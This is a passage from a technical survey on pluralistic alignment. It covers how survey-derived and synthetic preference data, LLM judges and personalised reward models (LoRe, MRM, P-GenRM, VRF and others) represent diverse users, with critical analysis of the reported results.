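The researchers arranged the questions into 59 groups and kept the groups about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped groups about perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal convictions and practices, such as belief in God, because these don't indicate what a chatbot should recommend. The boundary is not sharp, and two researchers who sorted the groups independently agreed on 79.7% of them. The team kept 41 groups after a further review.

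They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the population's mix of sex, age and education. Even with these proportions matched, a sample of 100 may give only a rough picture of opinion. If half of a country holds a view, the share in a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Each country's sample also covers 24 combinations of sex, age band and education, with about four people in each on average, which is too few to estimate opinion reliably within any one combination.

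The conversion has two stages:

1. A language model receives one respondent's demographic profile, one group of questions and the respondent's answers. It writes five questions that the person might ask a chatbot. Each comes with a short answer that fits the person's values and another that contradicts them.
2. A second prompt expands each short answer into a full response that keeps the same position.

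This makes 205 comparisons per respondent and 410,000 in total, although Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000. All the text is in English, so differences in language don't obscure differences in values. A developer who needs comparisons in another language would still face the problems of translating them.

One respondent is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education, who lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. In one generated question, her co-workers plan an unofficial strike over safety at their factory, which has had two accidents this month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred response advises her not to join and to report the dangers to the company or a government agency. The rejected response argues that management can't fire everyone and that continuing to work in an unsafe factory is the greater risk.

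The published example leaves out her survey answer, but the label implies that she was against joining such strikes. The language model added the factory, the accidents and the fear of dismissal. Someone who rejects unofficial strikes in general might still join one after two accidents, and nobody asked her about this case. The label is therefore the model's guess about how her general view applies to it.

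### What the conversion preserves

Agarwal and colleagues read 50 comparisons and found 98% of them faithful to the respondents' answers. A few contained misplaced details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

They also tested whether the synthetic data preserved differences between countries. A simple classifier given only a respondent's survey answers picked the right country out of five 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. For the synthetic data, the researchers averaged the differences between the embeddings of each respondent's preferred and rejected responses. A classifier using these averages was right 78.0% of the time.

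Subtracting the embeddings removes local details, such as a place name, that appear in both responses, but not those that appear only in the preferred one. Part of the 78.0% could therefore come from wording that the language models associate with a country rather than from its people's values.

The synthetic data also preserved differences between people in the same country, in the sense that the distances between respondents were spread about as widely as in the survey. But three language models writing varied scenarios would produce some spread even if all the respondents held the same values. A stricter test would check whether respondents who are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the synthetic data.

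### How much a model learns about one country

To test whether a model can learn from the comparisons, the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries. They compared the results with GLOBE, an older study of about 17,300 middle managers that scores societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how strongly they reward performance. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance between the model's scores and the country's scores on the nine dimensions.

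Training reduced the error by 15.7% for Japan and by up to 27.7% for India. For India, Agarwal and colleagues also generated comparisons from invented personas, using the same two stages but no survey answers.

| Training data for India | Comparisons | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.304 | – |
| Invented personas | about 5,000 | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| PLURAL, same amount | about 5,000 | 1.069 | 18.1% |
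| PLURAL, all | 18,096 | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, real survey answers reduced the error more than twice as much as invented personas. This is the study's best evidence that the survey adds information the language models don't already contain, although it comes from one country.

Much of the improvement, however, was not specific to India. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by 0.494 on average, but the five trained models differ by only 0.089, or 18% as much. If the Indian model is about as far from the others as the average pair, a model trained for one of the other countries would have an error of at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032 for India. This would be at least 0.272 below the untrained model's error, or three quarters of the full improvement of 0.361.

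The training method causes part of this convergence. When the researchers trained models on the preferred responses as examples instead of using DPO, the models kept up to 30% of the differences between countries. The study did not train reward models, so a developer would have to measure how much of these differences a reward model keeps.

The models also changed little on gender equality. The dataset keeps survey answers such as the view that men have more right to a job than women, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may prevent the models from adopting such views. Representing a population faithfully can therefore conflict with other aims, and a developer who removes such comparisons should say so when describing whom the data represent.

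### What the human evaluators judged

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific to evaluate the trained models' responses. Of these, 104 compared them with the untrained model's responses and chose the trained model's with a probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result for Brazil could be due to chance. The other 72 compared them with responses from a model trained on Community Alignment, and favoured the PLURAL model's responses 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

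These figures probably overstate the difference that users would notice on ordinary prompts, because the researchers picked the 36 prompts on which the LLM judge's scores for the two models differed most.

The evaluators also chose the response "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, whereas a reward model has to predict which response users themselves prefer. One Japanese evaluator said that Japanese society values harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The researchers asked about personal preferences too, but analysed only the judgements of what is typical, because their samples were too small and unrepresentative to estimate what a population prefers. A reward model trained on those judgements could serve many of the country's users badly.

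People like the Brazilian respondent hardly took part in the evaluation. Of the 75 Brazilian evaluators, 57 were men, three were in their fifties and none were older. Prolific had too few participants from Malaysia and Zimbabwe for any human evaluation there, so the synthetic data are hardest to check where developers would most need them.

### Filling in missing annotators

Within a single dataset, the people whose ratings are missing often belong to rare demographic groups. One collection of online comments rated for toxicity has 17,172 annotators with 2,535 combinations of demographic attributes, but each comment has fewer than five ratings on average, so almost all of the combinations are missing for any one comment.

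Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested whether an LLM could fill these gaps by rating texts in the role of a person with a given profile. The synthetic ratings matched human ones moderately well. They also tried several ways of blending the two, and the best one depended on the dataset, so a developer can't just copy a ratio from another dataset.

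They also built a model that makes better use of the human ratings. It combines representations of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics into one list of numbers x, and passes x to a few of several small networks called experts:

p = softmax(Wx + b), h = Σ pⱼ fⱼ(x).

Here p contains one weight for each expert, fⱼ is the output of expert j, and the sum includes only the two or three experts with the highest weights. A final layer turns h into a rating. People with similar backgrounds can share an expert, so a small group benefits from the ratings of others who judge texts similarly.

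On the toxicity data, this model predicted individual ratings more accurately than all its competitors in every demographic group. It did worse on a set of conversations rated for safety, where demographics explained little. Depending on the dataset, between 40% and 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and the test data, so the results are weaker evidence about groups whose members are absent from the training data.

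Synthetic ratings are most tempting for those groups. But if a group has no human ratings, the training data contain only the LLM's portrayal of the group, and there is nothing to check that portrayal against.

### Flattened and exaggerated groups

Researchers disagree about how LLMs misrepresent groups. An older criticism is that language models flatten groups, portraying their members as more alike than they are. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson make this criticism in the title of a 2025 paper, which Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) cite in *ALTRA-TEST*, a study of how to validate LLM judges.

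In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe the opposite problem, in which models exaggerate the differences between groups on attitudes linked to identity. They gave four models the demographics of real respondents to an American survey and to the World Values Survey, and asked for each person's answers. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The models exaggerated the influence of demographics for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did so at least as much as the smallest.

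The simulated answers also predicted individuals poorly. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The best model only tied with the table on the American survey, and the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the World Values Survey. A developer who has survey data should therefore use the real answers, as PLURAL does, before using a model to predict them.

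Flattening and exaggeration can be two parts of the same error. The share of variation that a group attribute explains is

share = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between the groups' averages and W is the variance within groups. The share rises if the groups move apart or if their members become more alike. In a test of which group a product team should target, Chen and colleagues found that the models widened the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. A fourfold gap multiplies B by 16. Starting from 1.5%, this alone would raise the share to only about 20%. If the same widening applied to the question about banks, W would also have to fall to about an eighth of its real value for the share to reach 67%.

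Both effects appear in ratings of a single Reddit comment. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compares how four men and four women rated the comment's offensiveness with the probabilities Llama 70B gave to each rating. The average treats the five ratings as the numbers 1 to 5.

| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
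| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Model, man's profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Model, woman's profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.2 |

The men and women had the same average rating, but the model predicted a gap of more than a point. It also assigned 84% probability to a single rating for women, although the four women had split between the two ends of the scale. Eight people and one comment are too few to generalise from, but the example shows why a developer should look at the spread of judgements within a group as well as the average.

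### Whom demographic prompting helps and hurts

Demographic prompting means telling the model to judge as a member of a stated group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested it on 23 open models, with 43,402 human ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They scored each prediction by

s = 1 − EMD / 4,

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the share of ratings that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the group's real one, multiplied by the number of steps they move. A perfect match scores 1.

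When the models were given no demographic information, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), the score was on average 0.089 higher for White than for Black annotators, a gap equivalent to moving 36% of the ratings by one step. For instruction-tuned models, the gap was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step. The models matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

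Adding a profile had little effect on instruction-tuned models on average across all groups, but it moved predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most of all on offensiveness. Combining two attributes, such as race and gender, made the harm on that task worse. Larger models had the same problem, but the models without instruction tuning did not, so instruction tuning may be a cause.

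A developer might turn to demographic prompting because a minority supplied few labels, but in these experiments the models would often have represented the minority better without the profile. The models rated single texts rather than comparing chatbot responses, so the pattern may differ for preferences. Even so, developers have to measure the effect of a profile separately for each group.

### When a model can beat a few human labels

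Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the case for using LLMs in this role. They ask the model to estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of asking it to imitate one member. For k estimates of the same share, the expected squared error is

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k,

where μ is the average bias, V the variance of a single estimate and γ the correlation between the estimators' errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. One person's estimate varies a great deal, while a model gives nearly the same answer each time. With few annotators, the model can therefore have the smaller error even if it is biased.

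Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 comments that at least 50 members of each target group had rated. For men, women and non-binary people, a single LLM estimate of the group's views was more accurate than a single person's estimate, whether or not that person belonged to the group. For women, one LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

That result is useful for a small budget, but three to five ratings are a low standard. If 70% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of three to five yes-or-no ratings is typically off by 20 to 26 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for 50 ratings. Asking the model again hardly reduces its error, which comes mainly from bias.

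The advantage may also come from a general sense of which comments are offensive, with little knowledge of the group. Amin and colleagues measured sensitivity to differences between groups separately from general skill, and found that people kept an advantage in some conditions. They also expect people to remain necessary for rare groups and for combinations of attributes, where the model has seen little relevant text.

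These findings are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues because estimating a group's average is a different task from reproducing its individual members, and a model can do the first fairly well while failing at the second. A developer can use the estimated share as the label when training a reward model. If a model estimates that 70% of a group prefers response A, the developer can give the two possible labels weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in the Bradley–Terry loss. This keeps the estimated disagreement, while a single simulated choice would record everyone as preferring A.

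### How a judge that ignores a minority can pass

A developer could try to settle these questions by testing whether an LLM judge can replace a human annotator. Omar and colleagues propose AltRA-Test for this purpose. It repeatedly draws items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the LLM's label, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. The judge passes if agreement falls by no more than a small margin, by default a tenth of the disagreement among people. Different people can label different items, which suits communities whose members each have little time.

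The standard test measures whether the judge preserves what annotators have in common, and that can hide a minority. Suppose nine annotators always prefer response A and one always prefers B. Two annotators drawn at random agree 80% of the time. A judge that always chooses A agrees with a random annotator 90% of the time. In a panel of two people and the judge, one pair is human and two pairs include the judge, so the average agreement is

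(80% + 90% + 90%) / 3 ≈ 87%.

The panel's agreement is higher with the judge than without it, even though the judge is wrong about the minority annotator every time. A judge that always chose B would lower the agreement to (80% + 10% + 10%) / 3 ≈ 33% and fail, even if it represented the minority faithfully.

Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two groups of annotators, split from 9–1 to 5–5. Each group had its own correct label for every item. Judges that followed the larger group often passed, even when they were somewhat less consistent than the human annotators, while judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated. The difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

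It also occurs in real data. Four judges passed the test on pooled safety ratings of 350 conversations from 123 people. When the researchers ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. Gemini-3.1 Pro and one version of GPT-5.6 failed only among Latinx annotators, and another version of GPT-5.6 failed in three groups.

The failures were narrow, and some may be due to chance. If the results were independent, a judge with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only 51% of the time. A failure in one group is therefore a reason to collect more labels there before rejecting the judge.

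Without group labels, a developer can use a stricter version of the test, which also rejects a judge if it makes the panel agree too much. This version would catch some flattening, but it needs far more data. In simulations with 200 items, it accepted a judge exactly as noisy as the people only 36% of the time.

### Checking the data group by group

The panel calculation leads to a simple condition that a developer can apply within each group. Let H be how often two members of the group choose the same response, and J how often the synthetic label matches a member's choice. Replacing one of three people with the synthetic label changes the panel's agreement by ⅔(J − H). With the default margin of 0.1 × (1 − H), the labels pass if

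J > H − 0.15 × (1 − H).

If members agree with each other 75% of the time, the synthetic labels have to match their choices more than about 71% of the time. When the responses appear in random order, correcting for chance agreement does not change the condition. A check based on it has five steps:

1. Choose the groups before seeing any results, and draw about 100 pairs from the synthetic data. Include enough pairs that differ in qualities on which the groups might disagree.
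2. Collect three labels per pair from members of each group. Thirty people labelling ten pairs each are better than three people labelling all 100.
3. Ask the annotators which response they prefer themselves. If the study also asks what is typical of their community, record those answers separately.
4. Calculate H and J in each group. Redraw the 100 pairs at random with replacement several hundred times, and accept the labels only if the condition holds in at least 95% of the draws.
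5. Compare the gaps between groups in the human and the synthetic labels, with and without demographic profiles in the prompt.

The last step catches exaggeration. Suppose each pair contrasts a formal response with an informal one, and the labels favour the formal response in these shares:

| | Older speakers | Younger speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Synthetic labels, no profile | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
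| Synthetic labels, with profiles | 95% | 10% | 85 points |

If the groups are the same size, the labels made with profiles look almost right overall (52.5% against 55%), but they nearly triple the gap between them. The labels made without profiles are accurate for younger speakers, so the developer could keep them for that group and spend the annotation budget on older speakers.

Three labels on each of 100 pairs cost about $390 per group at the crowdworker price, so testing 13 groups would cost about $5,070. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. For two responses in random order, this means that members choose the same one at least 60% of the time. Most of the preference datasets they examined fell below that level, where a pass is weak evidence because even random labels can pass when people barely agree.

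Developers can check data made from surveys more directly. A developer could give the survey to new people, generate comparisons from their answers, and have the same people choose between the responses without seeing the labels. This would show how often a general belief predicts a choice in a specific situation, which a developer can't learn from reading the generated text.

Some groups are too small to supply three labels per pair. If a developer can find only two members, those two people's choices can reveal obvious errors in the synthetic labels, but not how varied the group is. The developer should record the group as untested and keep its synthetic comparisons separate so that later human labels can replace them.

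## Fitting a reward model to one user from a few comparisons

A user can answer three pairwise comparisons in only eight different ways, so if every user compared the same three pairs, their answers could sort them into at most eight types. A personalised reward model has to rely on other people's data to make any finer predictions about a user.

Some methods give a shared reward model a description of the user along with each response. Others fit a small set of numbers for each user, or train an initial model that they can adjust with a few comparisons.

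### Describing the user to a shared model

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each user as a list of numbers, z. A small neural network called an encoder takes the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z. The reward model takes z along with the prompt and the response, so the same response can receive different scores for different users. During training, z is drawn at random from the distribution, which encourages sensible scores for users who fall between those in the data. Adapting to a new user requires only one pass of their comparisons through the encoder.

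When users supply few comparisons, the encoder can give everyone nearly the same distribution, so the scores no longer depend on the user. Lee and colleagues identify this failure, called posterior collapse, as a weakness of VPL. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also found in *LoRe* that z changed little when new users supplied more comparisons.

SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user in words instead of numbers. A language model proposes explanations for the user's past choices, turns them into a persona and selects the most informative comparisons as examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of an LLM judge or a trained reward model. For the shop worker who wanted a day off, the persona might mention a preference for short, practical answers. The persona stays the same for every request, although the user may want brevity while driving and a livelier style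 in casual conversation.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an LLM judge that writes a new persona for each request. The judge reads a few of the user's past comparisons, describes what the user probably wants in this situation, sets weighted criteria and scores the responses against them. When one user asked for music recommendations, the judge gave helpfulness 30 of 100 points and creativity 10. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, it left out creativity and gave philosophical engagement 15 points.

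Training has three stages:

1. A strong language model writes analyses of users' preferences. The researchers filter these and train the judge to imitate the rest.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge with 0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correctness. Coverage, from 0 to 1, measures how well the analysis matches preferences that the user stated or another model inferred. Correctness is 1 if the judge scores the user's choice higher. A correct verdict with 60% coverage earns 1.3, and a wrong one with full coverage earns 0.5.
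3. The judge trains on a growing share of difficult pairs, and only correctness counts.

### How few comparisons are enough for P-GenRM

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the judge with one to four past comparisons per user and tested them on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models.

| Past comparisons | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
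| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

The improvement from one comparison to three is too large to be chance, while the difference between three and four is negligible. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that ignored who the user was scored 67.2% on the same data. P-GenRM did no better than this baseline with two comparisons and clearly worse with one. A judge model that infers a persona from a single choice can easily overgeneralise.

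Three comparisons may not be enough for other users or datasets. Ryan and colleagues filtered the test data for users whose choices lend themselves to personalisation, so the benefit for an ordinary user is probably smaller. On a similarly filtered selection from PRISM, P-GenRM scored 65.3%, only 2 percentage points above the ordinary reward model.

Averaging several judgements helped more. P-GenRM can generate many analyses for the same user and average the scores. It can also judge the responses using the histories of similar users, found by sorting people into 50 clusters. With 16 analyses of the user's own history and 8 from similar users, accuracy rose to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Similar users' histories alone gave 66.9% and 57.7%, so they could not replace the user's own. Raising the number of similar users from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%. The method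 gives the average over similar users the same weight however many there are, which suggests that the additional users were too different.

### A weighted mix of shared rewards

A developer can also represent a user with a few numbers that directly determine the scores. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assign each user an ideal point in a space of responses, and predict that the user will prefer whichever response is closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes that all users share:

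a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K.

The weights w are at least 0 and add up to 1. The prototypes stay fixed for a new user, so the developer fits only the weights.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, mixes scores instead of ideal points. A user's reward is

r(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y),

where R₁ to R_B are basis rewards shared by all users and the weights again add up to 1. Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and response into 4,096 features. Each basis reward is a weighted sum of these features, so 8 basis rewards have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights, which training learns from all users' comparisons together.

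Fitting a separate weighted sum of the features to a new user would require estimating 4,096 weights. With LoRe, the developer keeps the 8 basis rewards fixed and estimates their 8 weights, only 7 of which are free because the weights have a fixed sum. If the basis rewards are exactly right, the √(d/n) rule of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao implies that this cuts the comparisons needed for a given error about 585-fold.

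Suppose one basis reward favours short answers, another detailed ones and a third friendly ones. (Learned basis rewards have no names, and what they measure may be less clear.) Of the shop worker's two responses, A is three sentences long and B is a page with headings. Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B on the first reward, 3 points lower on the second and the same on the third. For a user with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A's weighted score is 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 points higher than B's, and the model predicts a 69% chance that the user chooses A. For a user with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the gap is −1.7 and the chance is 15%.

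### When a user's taste lies outside the basis

Suppose a user cares most about formality, and two responses differ in formality but not in length, detail or friendliness. Each basis reward scores the two equally, so any set of weights gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. More comparisons from this user can't change that, and they can make other predictions worse. If the formal responses in those comparisons also happened to be longer, the fitted weights would reward length, and the model would then favour long answers even if they were informal.

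The loss in accuracy depends on how much of the user's taste the basis misses. Suppose a user always chooses the response with the higher true reward, and the parts of the reward gap that the basis can and can't express are independent and normally distributed. If 20% of the gap's variance lies outside the basis, even perfectly fitted weights predict only 85% of the choices. At 50% the limit is 75%, and at 80% it is 65%.

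The weights also can't be negative, so if a user dislikes what one basis reward favours, the model can do no more than give that reward a weight of 0, unless another basis reward favours the opposite.

More basis rewards would cover more tastes but require more data from each user. Going from 8 basis rewards to 50 raises the number of free weights from 7 to 49, so reaching the same error takes seven times as many comparisons. Chen and colleagues observed this trade-off with artificial users, where models with more prototypes needed more comparisons to fit each new user.

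People whose tastes lie outside the basis are likely to come from communities that supplied little of the training data. The usual tests do not measure how well a method serves these people. Bose and colleagues, for example, randomly split PRISM's participants into those whose data trained the basis and those who stood in for new users, so both groups had roughly the same mix of backgrounds.

LoRe's best results also come from simulated users, whose preferences were weighted mixes of ten existing reward models. This favoured LoRe because it assumes exactly that structure. With nine comparisons from each new user, LoRe's accuracy was 93.3% for the most diverse population, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model.

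### Learning where to start

With very few comparisons, the result depends heavily on the starting weights. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) proposes meta reward modelling (MRM), which learns these weights. It applies MAML, the meta-learning method that Lin and colleagues used for languages, with each user in place of a language. The inner step adjusts only the user's own few weights, while the outer step improves the shared starting weights and the basis rewards.

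Ordinary MAML gives every user's loss equal weight, so it may fit people with unusual preferences poorly. MRM multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold set at about the median loss and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

On PRISM, MRM predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary reward model built on the same features. MRM reached 65.2% with a newer set of features, which the ordinary model did not get. On summaries of Reddit posts, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons, MRM scored 69.0% and the ordinary model 67.8%.

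The table shows what each part of MRM contributes for new users on PRISM.

| Version | All new users | Lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without the extra weight on poorly served users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| Without learned starting weights | 63.1% | 36.1% |

MRM as a whole helps the lowest-scoring tenth of users by 1.8 points, no more than it helps everyone. Chance could explain most of this group's low accuracy of 37.9%, because each user has few test comparisons, so the figure does not necessarily mean that the model learned the opposite of what these users want. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

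It is also unclear how much MRM adapts to each person. It uses two basis rewards, and Cai and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from more. With two weights, only their relative size and signs affect which response ranks higher. The reported settings for PRISM are one adaptation step with a learning rate of 0.001, which moves each weight by about 0.001 with the optimiser used. Unless the starting weights are very small, that hardly changes the ranking, so much of the gain may come from better shared rewards. Testing the unadapted starting weights on new users would show how much the adaptation contributes.

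### Conflicting results on the same data

Three of these teams tested both their own and earlier methods on PRISM. The LoRe and MRM studies measured accuracy for new users, while the P-GenRM study used the filtered selection. Results can therefore be compared only within a column.

| Method | LoRe study | MRM study | P-GenRM study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 61.0% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
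| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained reward model | – | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | – |
| MRM | – | 64.9% | – |
| P-GenRM, one analysis | – | – | 65.3% |

VPL and PAL scored below the ordinary reward model in all three studies, although the difference for VPL in the MRM study is too small to matter. In each column, the method the team proposed scored highest.

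The results for LoRe contradict each other. Bose and colleagues report a 10-point gain over an ordinary reward model from an average of 3.9 examples per new user, while Cai and colleagues found a loss of about 1 point. Both teams kept users with at least six dialogues, split them randomly into halves and averaged over 20 splits, and nothing in their descriptions explains the difference. Developers shouldn't count on the 10-point gain until someone else reproduces it.

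With 50 comparisons per new user, both teams found that LoRe beat the ordinary model on the Reddit summaries. The margin was 2.4 to 6.2 points in Bose and colleagues' tests and 0.6 to 0.8 points in Cai and colleagues' tests.

The data may also limit how much any method can gain from personalisation. The annotators who compared the Reddit summaries followed detailed instructions, and Chen and colleagues argue that such instructions remove much of the difference between people. On this data, PAL scored 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.3% with one, which allows no personalisation.

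### Taking uncertainty into account

LoRe and MRM give each user one set of weights, whether it rests on two comparisons or two hundred. Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorisation (VRF), from April 2026, also keeps track of how certain the estimate is. An encoder turns each comparison i into a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² in a space of preferences. The user's distribution combines them and gives more weight to the more certain ones:

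μ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), σ² = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 1 and another gives −1 with variance 4, the combined mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.8.

Each basis reward has a distribution in the same space as the user's. The closer the two distributions are in mean and spread, the more weight the basis reward gets. All users share the basis distributions, so a person with little data benefits from patterns in everyone else's data, and adding a new user requires no optimisation.

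VRF also reduces the predicted score gap when the basis rewards disagree. If m is the weighted average of their gaps and v the weighted variance, the predicted probability is

P = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ is the logistic function.

Suppose two basis rewards give gaps of 3 and −1, and the user's weights are 0.5 each. Then m = 1 and v = 4, and the correction lowers P from 73% to 65%. If all the user's weight is on the first reward, v = 0 and P stays at 95%. The correction divides by a positive number, so it never changes which response ranks higher. It therefore affects accuracy only through training, where it reduces the influence of comparisons on which the model is unsure about the user.

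The formula for σ² makes the variance shrink with every added comparison, even when the comparisons contradict each other. Two equally certain comparisons that point in opposite directions give a mean of 0 and half the variance of either one, so the estimate wrongly becomes more certain when the user is inconsistent. VRF can still reflect the conflict indirectly, because a mean halfway between two basis rewards spreads the weights over both.

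Lee and colleagues report that VRF is more accurate than VPL, PAL and LoRe for both known and new users on three datasets, including PRISM and the Reddit summaries. They did not compare it with MRM or P-GenRM.

### Why a history in the prompt may not be enough

Many personalised reward models receive the user's past comparisons in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models use the labels that mark which response the user chose and which they rejected. They swapped these labels in the past comparisons and left the text unchanged. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite taste, yet the models kept about 86% of their originally correct predictions.

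Adding the user's history raised training accuracy on one dataset from about 49% to between 97% and 99.8%, so the models were using it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as the topics of a user's earlier questions. A model that identifies users by topic can learn their preferences during training, but this doesn't help with a new user.

Some of the 86% of predictions may have been right for the swapped user too. Someone who dislikes long answers and someone who likes them may both reject an off-topic answer, so some predictions should stay the same after the swap. General reward models became less accurate on Ma and colleagues' benchmark when their input included a user's past questions, which suggests the same problem.

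Wang and colleagues' remedy, from September 2026, is preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT). It stores the history in the model's weights instead of the prompt. The reward model reads each past comparison and records its internal activations at the end of the chosen response (k⁺) and the rejected one (k⁻). In selected layers, it then changes one weight matrix W:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where η is a step size and v a direction derived from the weights that produce the final score. For a new response with activations k, the layer's output changes by η v × (k⁺·k − k⁻·k). If the new response has a similarity of 0.9 to the response the user chose and 0.4 to the one they rejected, the change is 0.5ηv. Swapping the labels turns it into −0.5ηv, so the labels have a direct effect on the score.

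The update requires only a forward pass. Later prompts can then omit the history, which makes scoring faster. Wang and colleagues report accuracy up to 5.85 points above the best competing method.

Their swap test covered reward models that output a score directly. A judge such as P-GenRM first writes out what the past choices imply, which may make it less likely to ignore the labels. Developers can run the same test on any model that takes a user's history as input, without collecting new data.

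### Choosing a method

The methods differ more clearly in cost and readability than in accuracy.

| Method | Stored for each user | Work to add a user | Work to score a response | Readable profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | A list of numbers (512 in one test) | One encoder pass | Ordinary | No |
| SynthesizeMe | A persona and selected comparisons | Several generated texts | Longer prompt | Yes |
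| P-GenRM | About three comparisons | None | 1 to 24 written analyses | Yes |
| PAL, LoRe | 2 to 50 weights | Short optimisation | Ordinary | No |
| MRM | 2 weights | One or a few training steps | Ordinary | No |
| VRF | One weight per basis reward | One encoder pass | Ordinary | No |
| P-TTT | Weight changes in selected layers | One pass over the history | Ordinary | No |

LoRe and MRM need the least computation when there are many users. The language model computes a response's features once, and scoring the response for each additional user takes only a few multiplications. P-GenRM generates a new analysis for every user and request. On eight powerful GPUs, it took 14 minutes to process the Chatbot Arena test set with one analysis per judgement and 23 minutes with 24 analyses per judgement. That may be acceptable for labelling training data, but it is slow for choosing among many responses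 while a user waits.

Users can correct a readable profile. If P-GenRM's analysis lists a dislike of humour, the user can object, whereas nobody can tell from LoRe's weights what preferences the model has inferred. A system with readable profiles can also ask users for their preferences instead of inferring them. In a small test on PRISM with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, adding a user's own statement of how an AI should answer raised accuracy from 62.4% to 64.2%, while adding a persona inferred from past choices raised it to 64.0%. These differences could be due to chance, but writing a sentence takes a user less effort than making three comparisons.

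For a user with no more than two comparisons, the evidence favours an ordinary reward model, perhaps with the user's stated preference in the prompt. From about three comparisons, P-GenRM has the best results where generating a written analysis is practical, while MRM offers a much smaller gain with almost no extra computation per user. With around 50, LoRe's weights are also worth fitting. A developer should always test the personalised model against an ordinary one built on the same features, since several methods in these studies did worse than the ordinary model.

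## Adding synthetic and unlabelled data for individual users

Few public datasets record which person made which choice, so a developer may not have data from enough real users to learn how tastes vary. The developer can add data by inventing users, having a language model make their choices, and training on those choices before adapting to real people. Another option is to keep the real users and have the reward model predict what each of them would think of responses they have not judged. A larger reward model does not make up for a lack of data. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, an open reward model, was more accurate than the 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains.

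### Learning to adapt from invented users

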